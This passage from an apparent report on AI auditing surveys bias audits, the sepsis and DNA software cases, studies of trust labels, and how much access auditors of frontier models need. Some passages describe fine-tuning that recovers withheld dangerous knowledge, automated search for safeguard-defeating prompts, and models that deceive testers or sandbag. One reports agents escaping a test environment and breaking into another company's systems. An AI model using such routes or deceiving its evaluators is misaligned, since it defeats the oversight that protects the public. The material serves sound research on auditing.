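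Few applicants would have found an audit summary. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search as a job seeker might for audit reports and the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the tool. The students searched in the fall of 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The sample leaned toward companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent after someone applied.

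The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tool, and others could decide that the law did not cover theirs. The law applies if the software's score counts for more than any other factor, overrules other conclusions or is the only thing considered, so two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. A similar problem arises in Dye's model, where outsiders learn little from silence because they don't know who has something to disclose.

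Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024), people in the audit industry told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues that many and perhaps most of the hiring tools on the market violate the rule, although it is possible that nearly all of them meet it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with two low ratios. They could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

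An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine for breaking the law is $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and posting a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to bring one. All of this is circumstantial, since nobody outside can count the unposted audits, but it fits selective disclosure better than any other explanation offered.

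Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department's first two years of enforcement and called its system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The department had identified one problem in the 32 posted bias audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department mainly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. It agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, having the tools demonstrated.

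DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, suggests that they consider having outside counsel conduct a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits. Opponents in a lawsuit generally can't obtain a review protected by legal privilege. A law meant to make audits public may therefore also be prompting private ones.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals can check a vendor's tool against their own records of what happened to patients, even if the vendor shares very little. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, sells software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly damage organs and kill. Hundreds of hospitals were using the software before any independent team published a large test of it. Epic had developed and tested it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, but released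 little about how well it worked.

Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested the model without a commission from Epic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Ötleş and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false alarms. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

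The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, and the Michigan team measured 0.63.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before relying on the model, and pointed out that hospitals using its software could see the full formula. The tuning objection is only partly convincing, because moving the alert threshold trades missed cases for false alarms but cannot change the area under the curve. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients might raise that area. Some of the gap may also come from the two sides' different definitions of sepsis.

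Timing could explain more of it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model scored 0.87 at the same hospital when they counted predictions from the whole stay. The score fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and a warning is of little use by then. A developer could honestly report a high score and still mislead hospitals if it didn't disclose which predictions it had counted.

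In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes addressed some of the main criticisms, although Epic did not say the Michigan study prompted them.

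### TrueAllele and *State v. Pickett*

Defendants are less able than hospitals to check a tool's accuracy, because nobody has a record of the right answer to compare with the software's. TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, interprets DNA samples that mix material from several people and are too complex for traditional methods. It calculates how many times more probable the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated stranger had.

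Prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use a TrueAllele result against Corey Pickett, who was accused of murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. His lawyers asked to see the source code to challenge the program's reliability. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, replied that the code was a trade secret and that reading it was unnecessary because dozens of validation studies, some of them peer-reviewed, had tested the program on samples with known contributors. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take a person more than eight years. The company offered to let the defense's expert inspect the code, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would have to accept liability of $1 million for a breach.

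The trial judge refused to order wider access. In February 2021 an appeals court reversed that decision in *State v. Pickett*. It ruled that the defense's experts could examine the code, along with records of testing, bugs and changes, under a protective order to keep the material confidential. The judges were not satisfied with the validation studies alone, partly because people connected to the company had taken part in many of them. They also pointed to similar programs whose faults were found only after the programs were in use. Coding errors in one of these, STRmix, had affected 60 criminal cases in Australia.

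The protective order would let the defense check the code without revealing it to Cybergenetics' competitors. Pickett's experts would have a strong reason to look for mistakes, because they would be working for the person whom an error could send to prison. ORCAA and the Northeastern team each worked under contract to the company they were examining. Pickett's experts could also present their findings at a hearing, where Cybergenetics could respond.

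The court decided who could look at the code, but not whether TrueAllele was reliable. Defendants facing TrueAllele evidence in other states would still have to argue for access, and courts in several of those states had already refused similar requests.

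## Does publishing an audit change what people believe or what companies do?

HireVue quoted its auditor to persuade people that its software was fair, while New York City makes employers post their bias audits mainly to push them toward fairer tools. A published audit can achieve one aim without the other, since a company might win trust with a reassuring summary and fix nothing, or fix a fault after bad publicity and still be distrusted. The evidence on belief comes mostly from experiments with invented AI systems, and the evidence on conduct comes from the public record of real companies' actions.

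### Wanting audits and believing one

In September 2026 four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in development, but distrust of them soon became an obstacle. Olson (2026) reported in the Axios article *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that critics among investors and Trump administration officials suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect their lead. Skeptics also objected that METR, which Anthropic had suggested as a possible third-party evaluator, had too many financial and personal ties to the company. These critics were influential people with interests of their own, so their views are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

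The public seems to like the idea of an audit. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census by age and gender. They showed participants the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss label for digital services that pass an outside audit against 35 criteria. Of the participants, 81% said they would rather use an AI system with the label than one without it, and 71% said they would be more likely to accept a decision from a labeled system.

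These answers are unsurprising, since the questions mentioned no drawback to having the label. The answers show that people prefer some check to none, but not that they would believe any particular audit. Someone could strongly support independent testing and still have good reason to doubt HireVue's audit. Only 55% of the same participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. In separate interviews with 12 people, the researchers heard that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they certify. Only two of the 12 found that "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, meant what they had expected.

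### Do labels raise trust?

Scharowski's team also measured trust directly. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendation. For each, they answered the question "how much would you trust the AI in the scenario presented?" on a scale from 0 to 100. After learning about the label, they rated the same two systems again, this time assuming both had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones.

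The study had no control group that gave two ratings without hearing about a label, and some participants may have raised their ratings because they could guess what the researchers were looking for. More seriously, the label sets no standard for accuracy. Its criteria cover matters such as encryption, privacy and keeping the service running, so a participant who had picked medical diagnosis learned nothing about how often the system misses a disease. Some interviewees noticed the omission and worried that a label could encourage "blind trust". In O'Neill's terms, the label raised trust without giving people much evidence that the system deserved it.

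de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the control-group problem by randomly deciding who saw a label. Their participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applicants with a fictional AI system called MyJob. In the first experiment, with 128 people, those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label rated the system's competence about one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not. The second experiment used the same scenario with 232 people, and the same kind of label raised the rating by about two points. Both samples were mostly Germans whom the researchers had recruited through social media and direct messages. When an effect doubles between two such similar experiments, its direction is more believable than its size.

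The second experiment also tested a longer label, which listed seven principles of trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. People trusted the system about half a point more with this label than with the plain one, even though the longer label contained no test results or description of how anyone had checked the system. A company could probably get a similar benefit by publishing a list of admirable principles next to the word "audited".

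By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported a preregistered online experiment in which trust seals generally made no difference to how much people trusted an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may help explain why the studies disagree, because a label from an unknown or suspect body gives readers little reason to change their minds. If so, a METR verdict would do little to reassure the skeptics in Olson's article, however good the work behind it. Participants in the experiment wanted verification more than anything else a seal could offer, but they understood verification seals the least.

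Even where a label raises trust, the effect may fade once people have used the system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of an academic experiment, describes 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. They trusted a certified system somewhat more before they started. Afterward, their trust depended mostly on how well the system had performed, and they were more disappointed by a bad system if it had been certified. Users can only adjust their trust this way if they can see the system's mistakes. A job applicant sees one rejection and can't tell whether the software is unfair, so a misleading label could keep raising applicants' trust for a long time.

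Labels can also affect how people see unlabeled systems. In the third experiment by de Almeida's team, 846 people in the UK each rated two AI systems in turn. The second system never had a label, and the first had one for only some participants. Those who had just seen a labeled system trusted the unlabeled one less. This is a mild version of the reasoning in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, where buyers treat silence as bad news. It suggests that people become warier of a missing audit once they know that other companies have one. But the experiment can't show whether the wariness was justified, because the systems were fictional and the second one had no hidden failure.

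### Does more information help?

A bare label can raise trust for poor reasons, but publishing more of the audit may not solve this. A small 2016 experiment is often cited as a reason for caution. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec studied 103 people on an online course who had marked each other's essays. A statistical procedure then adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or careless marking. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to see their final grade alone, the grade with an explanation of the adjustment, or the grade, the explanation and the raw marks from their peers. The learners then answered questions about how fair and accurate the process was and how well they understood it. Kizilcec combined their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

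| What learners saw | Average trust if the grade was about as expected | Average trust if the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and raw marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among disappointed learners, the explanation raised trust, and adding the raw marks lowered it again. The amount of information made no clear difference to the other learners' trust. Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for moderate transparency. The raw marks may have lowered trust by confusing people, since learners who saw them reported understanding the process less well than those who got only the explanation.

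This experiment does not justify publishing summaries instead of full audits. It divided 103 people into six groups, so each average rests on few answers, and it was about grades, with no auditor involved. The explanation also presented the adjustment favorably, as a correction for harsh and unreliable markers. Most importantly, lower trust was not necessarily a worse result, because a learner who saw the raw marks and judged the adjustment unfair might have been right. Kizilcec did not measure whether the people who lost trust had good grounds.

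To test whether information improves people's judgment, researchers need systems whose quality they know. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a simulated market of good and bad AI systems. Participants worked through tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Two scores determined a system's quality, one for its accuracy and one for the data behind it. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and others saw both.

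People who saw only the accuracy score handed over about as many decisions to AI as people who saw nothing, but they chose better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems dominated the market. This is much closer than a higher trust rating to what O'Neill wants from an audit, because people shifted their reliance to systems that deserved it more.

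Participants who saw both scores avoided bad systems well but were still too cautious. They gave only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had always delegated. Erlei's team tested full disclosure only in the market with the most bad systems, so the experiment doesn't show how it would work in other markets. The experiment gives some support to the two-page summary in the triage example, which could help a patient choose well without teaching her how the program works. But the scores in the experiment were true and every system had to show them, whereas a company that writes its own summary can choose which number to include.

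### Companies named in a public audit

The best-known evidence on whether publishing an audit changes what companies do comes from an audit of software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. Gender Shades, published in 2018 by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and named the companies in its results. The software was about 99% accurate for white men but misclassified as many as 35% of darker-skinned women.

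For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 on the three companies' current products and on those of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. But Amazon's software got 31.4% of darker-skinned women wrong, and Kairos's got 22.5% wrong.

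Naming companies in public seems to have had a strong effect, especially since Amazon and Kairos could have read the same audit and checked their own products. Microsoft also wrote publicly about changing its training data and testing practices after the audit came out. But the study does not prove that the audit caused the improvements, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM. The study compared only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. The first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. Because the second test used the same photographs as the first, a company could also have improved more on those faces than on faces in general.

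A confidential audit can inform a company of a fault without embarrassing it publicly. If IBM, Microsoft and Megvii hadn't known how badly their products performed on darker-skinned women, a private report might have been enough, but if they had known and not cared, only publicity would have made them act. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group of companies that received the same results in private.

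### Responses to evaluations of frontier models

Public findings about frontier models seem to have had a much weaker effect. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, 211 were adverse test results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could point to a safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these 211, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

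The researchers then looked for a public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The study also found that governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, with binding action in only one case.

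Suppose an institute reports that a certain kind of prompt gets a chatbot to help with a cyberattack, and the company installs a new filter. The study counts this as a response only if the company announces the filter and credits the institute. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since describing a fix can help attackers look for a way around it, and crediting a critic means admitting the fault. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 findings without a counted response, they would have dealt with 57% of the significant risks instead of 14%. The 86% figure is therefore better read as the maximum share of these findings that companies ignored.

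The study also could not include findings that never became public. These include some of the problems that government testers found before a model's release and developers then fixed, as well as private warnings that companies disregarded. Outsiders don't know which are more common. The published record could even overstate how often companies act on findings, if companies with a say over publication are more willing to release a finding once they have dealt with it. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to the latest findings.

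Some of the contrast with Gender Shades comes from how the researchers measured change. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products, so they would have caught an improvement that a company never announced. The Belfer Center relied on what companies wrote. One advantage of its 25 documented responses as evidence is that the company itself connected each change to the evaluation. The contrast may also be partly real. Gender Shades gave each company a simple, embarrassing number that more varied training photographs could do much to improve, while many faults in frontier models are probably harder to fix.

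Even if companies had quietly fixed most of the problems, the public could not have known. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up, like those in industries such as food, drugs and transportation.

### Comparisons still to be made

None of these experiments gave some people a full audit report and others a redacted one. Erlei's team came closest, but the researchers themselves chose what to hide, and they hid the same score for every system. Readers of a redacted report know that the company may have chosen what to remove, and could take the redactions as a sensible precaution or a sign of guilt. An experiment could use two versions of the triage program described earlier, one safe for patients over 80 and one unsafe for them, and show people a full report, a redacted report or only the verdict. It should measure how much more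 people trust the safe version than the unsafe one under each kind of report, because average trust alone would only show which report was most reassuring.

The studies of conduct also do not show whether companies respond to the information in an audit or to the publicity. Evaluators could investigate this without persuading anyone to join a randomized trial. They could send a company its results privately, retest the product after three months, publish the results, and retest it three months later. Companies that expected publication would have a reason to act early, so the evaluators would also need cases in which the company knew the findings would stay private.

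## How much must an auditor see before its verdict carries weight?

How much an auditor must see depends on the question it is trying to answer. If the company lets it see very little, readers will have little basis for judging the system, even if the auditor publishes everything it did. ORCAA did not examine HireVue's code. The Northeastern team read pymetrics' code and learned that a data scientist could skip the fairness check. An auditor who only played the company's games and looked at the scores would have been unlikely to discover this.

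### Four kinds of access

Suppose a company says that its chatbot will not help anyone make a nerve agent, and an auditor wants to check.

With black-box access, the auditor types in prompts and reads the replies. A single reply with usable instructions disproves the claim, but the auditor can't prove it true because there are far too many possible prompts to try. Refusals are also ambiguous. The model may lack the chemistry knowledge, it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the prompt. A company can clear up some of this by letting the auditor switch off the filters and query a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

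Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as its output probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. An auditor who sees those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular reply is without waiting for it to appear. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, though a product with millions of users would produce it regularly. The auditor can't tell from the probabilities whether the model has lost its dangerous knowledge or only learned to withhold it.

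An auditor with white-box access can answer that question much better, because it can inspect and change the model's weights. It can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on a few harmful examples. If the model then gives detailed instructions for making the nerve agent, the knowledge was probably there already, and a thief who stole the weights could recover it the same way. The auditor can also calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the reply, and use this to search automatically for prompts that defeat the safeguards, including some that look like gibberish and that a human tester would never think of. But the auditor can't learn from the weights whether the company knew about the danger when it launched the chatbot.

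An auditor needs outside-the-box access, meaning the training data, source code, internal test results and staff, to find evidence such as a memo in which the company's own testers warned about nerve agents. But a memo can also describe a safeguard that no longer works, and an auditor who cannot query the model would not find out.

People define these categories differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning outside the box. Auditors who report "grey-box access" should therefore specify what they were able to do.

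### The case against relying on queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of the argument that querying a system is not enough to audit it rigorously. Until then, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading models had worked with black-box access and a few documents. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

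One example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access could ask the same questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers, but a different question might still reveal the bias. An auditor with white-box access could train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't pander to them. This is stronger evidence than a set of similar answers, although a better classifier might succeed. The test is less useful when the classifier succeeds, because a model can register a user's politics without acting on them.

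A developer that knows which prompts an auditor uses can correct the answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues worry that weak audits do harm by creating unjustified trust, and that regulators will come to accept black-box testing as normal because companies started with it. They conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had. This would burden a company very little, and without it readers can't tell whether an auditor examined the model's internals or only spent an afternoon typing prompts.

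Their paper surveys techniques and doesn't measure how much more reliable an audit becomes with more access. To measure that, researchers have to give the same auditor different amounts of access and compare the results, as Goyal, Cen and Ho did in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

### Can more data make up for less access?

In this study, Goyal and colleagues trained a small neural network to act as the auditor, using only the information they allowed it. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and the last one produces the output. For each of three kinds of audit, the researchers varied how many of the audited model's layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and the auditor's size, as a stand-in for computing power.

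In the first task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. The task used 1,650 small models built with varying amounts of bias. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to as many as 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the auditor was fairly large. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the bias is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor could already see the outputs.

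The second task was to catch a company that cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different input. An auditor that saw only the model's final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Its average score rose from 0.5 to about 0.7 when it could also see the model's raw scores and all its internal layers. On this scale, which was also used for Epic's sepsis model, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This finding limits the fairness result. An auditor can measure bias from outputs alone if they come from the system it is auditing, but in this experiment it could not confirm that from the predictions.

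For the third task, the auditor had to detect lies told by four openly available language models:

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 example conversations, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 example conversations, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 example conversations, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access to further layers added almost nothing on average. Mistral, one of the four models, was an exception, since more data could make up for the missing layers.

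Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can partly replace one another, and that the best mix depends on the audit. If a company refuses to show an auditor its model's internals, the auditor could ask for more queries instead. That seems a good substitute in a fairness audit of an honest company, but a poor one if the auditor suspects cheating.

The study makes some generous assumptions. The auditor learned from examples with known right answers, which real auditors rarely have. In the first two tasks, the audited models were tiny and the data was artificial. The charts of resource trade-offs show the best of 64 runs, while a real auditor may get one attempt. However, a cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources.

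This study also defines access only as the number of layers the auditor can see, while real disputes are often about other kinds of access. Goyal and colleagues describe METR's investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the break-in, and more computing power would not have made up for that.

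The study also leaves out weights and training data. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier contest in which a team with both found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The contest supports the argument for deeper access, but it can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". A test through an ordinary paid account doesn't qualify, however skilful it is. Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of auditing. Several co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their field would grow if companies took their advice.

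One proposal is that auditors judge the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the danger the company poses. A company's public chatbot may be well protected while an internal version with fewer safeguards has access to more tools. Or the company may secure the chatbot against misuse but leave the servers that hold its weights exposed to thieves.

Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how far an audit has gone toward ruling out such mistakes:

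| Level | Time | Scope | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; output scores; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | One or more systems, and company practices | Partial internals; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
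| AAL-3 | Several years | All the company's activities | Full internals of every model; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The whole company, on the assumption that it may cheat | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

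Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice as of January 2026 at AAL-1 and most outside testing below it. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026, though a company might still decline one. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

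Even AAL-1 is a modest standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such a check would not count as an audit under some other industries' rules, since the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. An AAL-1 auditor could notice that a careless company had not followed its own written policy, but a dishonest company could pass by giving the auditor false records.

The levels also rank audits without giving an error rate for each kind. Nobody has measured what share of unsafe systems an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit would pass, which is the unknown rate in the Bayes example. A reader who knows the level knows what the auditor examined, but still has to guess how much confidence that justifies.

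Auditors also often have too little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. In one week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Charnock and colleagues' scale for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, AL1 to AL3, is easy to confuse with the AALs.

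### Could companies publish more instead?

Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency can't replace confidential access, and they expect private information to become more important. They cite the need for secrecy and expertise, the systems that companies use only internally, and future models that may deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on a test. An auditor would struggle to detect such deception from a model's outputs alone.

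Judging a company's conduct probably requires inside access. If a company publishes a long account of how it protects its internal models, outsiders can read its claims but can't check them. An auditor has to compare the account with the company's records and talk to its staff.

Their argument is weaker for questions about the model itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can then do white-box tests. Goyal and colleagues examined the internals of the four language models in their lie-detection task without access to confidential files. Secrecy about a model's internals is therefore partly the developer's choice, although publishing a dangerous model's weights to make it easier to audit would be reckless, because anyone could then remove its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues mostly set open models aside, and they admit that legitimate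 secrecy explains only part of what is missing from companies' reports.

The public needs just as much information even when auditors need private access. Brundage and colleagues treat public disclosure as the foundation for auditing. An auditor who has read the full documents can tell readers whether the company's redactions are reasonable, though how much it may say depends on the publication terms in its contract.

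### What deeper access costs

Giving an auditor more access also increases the risk of leaks and misuse. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one could accidentally leak prompts that defeat the safeguards. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

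A company can reduce these risks without going back to black-box testing. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors send programs to run there, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. For more sensitive work, auditors can come to a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Cryptography may eventually allow some checks that reveal only their results to the auditor. Casper and colleagues point out that companies already run a similar risk with their own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire. But when auditors work on the company's servers, the company may be able to watch their tests and prepare for them next time, so the arrangement must also protect the auditor's secrets.

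All of this takes staff time, because somebody has to set up the secure environment, supervise the visitors and answer their questions. The people who can do this may be busy preparing the launch. A longer audit can also delay a release, and if developers keep changing the model during the audit, the auditor may end up testing a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits might outweigh these burdens, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This is weak evidence, because most of those assessments were shallow, and a company that accepts a week of queries may still find a month inside its systems too much.

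Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers could easily pay this, so they probably have more reason to worry about leaks and delays than about the price.

### When auditors' methods lag behind

Auditors might not know how to use more access, and the lie-detection results give this concern some support. With full access and the most data, the auditor averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. For some kinds, seeing more of the model's internals made the auditor worse, perhaps because it had learned details specific to its training examples. So a company could give an auditor everything it asked for and still get a confident wrong answer.

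Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern, noting that evaluations often miss failures and that standards in other industries take years to update, while AI abilities can change within months. Auditors also face more mundane problems, such as a provider that switches to a weaker model when its servers are busy and doesn't tell them.

The objection is weaker against outside-the-box access, because an auditor doesn't need new science to check whether a company followed its own release procedure, or whether its managers read a warning before they approved a launch. Because of the lag, auditors should be modest in their conclusions about what a model knows or intends. But the lag is a poor reason to refuse them access, since outside researchers need to work with advanced models to develop better methods. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that these researchers would struggle to develop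 such methods without enough access.

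## Who controls what the public learns from audits of frontier models?

An auditor who has spent weeks inside an AI company usually knows far more than it is allowed to publish. What the public learns depends on who writes the published document and on the contract that gave the auditor access. Companies and evaluators mostly settled these terms in private until September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised outside evaluators the freedom to work as they saw fit and then had to negotiate what that meant.

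### Four routes to the public

When an evaluator's results appear in a developer's system card, the developer decides how much to include, where to put it and what to say about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged that although the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

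A reporting standard can narrow that choice. In 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), starting with tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer that follows it explains which threat a test represents, how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well, and how the model's score compares with human performance. Outside experts can use these details to tell a demanding test from an easy one. But readers can't use the standard to tell whether a company has left out a test.

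An evaluator that writes its own report chooses the wording and emphasis, as far as its contract allows. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR marks 12 as partnerships with a developer, and all 12 cover OpenAI or Anthropic models, whose weights are secret. METR produced the other three without company involvement, and they cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR could test a model with secret weights through an ordinary account after its release, but it would need the developer's cooperation to access the model earlier or without its safeguards.

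A company can also write a risk report and ask an outsider to review it, which gives readers both the company's report and the outsider's review. METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of contributing to a later catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR. METR then obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both organizations revised their documents several times.

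A reviewer who has read both the full and redacted drafts can tell the public whether the redacted one leaves out anything important. But the company still chooses the question, and the reviewer mostly responds to the company's argument. Private revisions can make the report more accurate, but readers never see the mistakes that the reviewer persuaded the company to correct, and may think the company's own reasoning was better than it was.

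Researchers who test a product without permission keep full control of what they write, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. But a company's terms of service may forbid steps that a safety test requires, such as trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and researchers who break them could lose their accounts or be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to ban or sue people who study safety in good faith. They thought companies' own researcher access programs were a poor substitute, partly because those programs are not independent of the companies' interests.

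A safe harbor would mainly help people who can already use the system. They would still need the company's agreement, and usually a contract, to read its incident reports or test a model that runs only on its internal servers.

### What the contract can allow

Four contract terms largely determine what the public learns from an audit. The triage program described earlier, which met its overall limit but missed too many emergencies among patients over 80, shows how they work.

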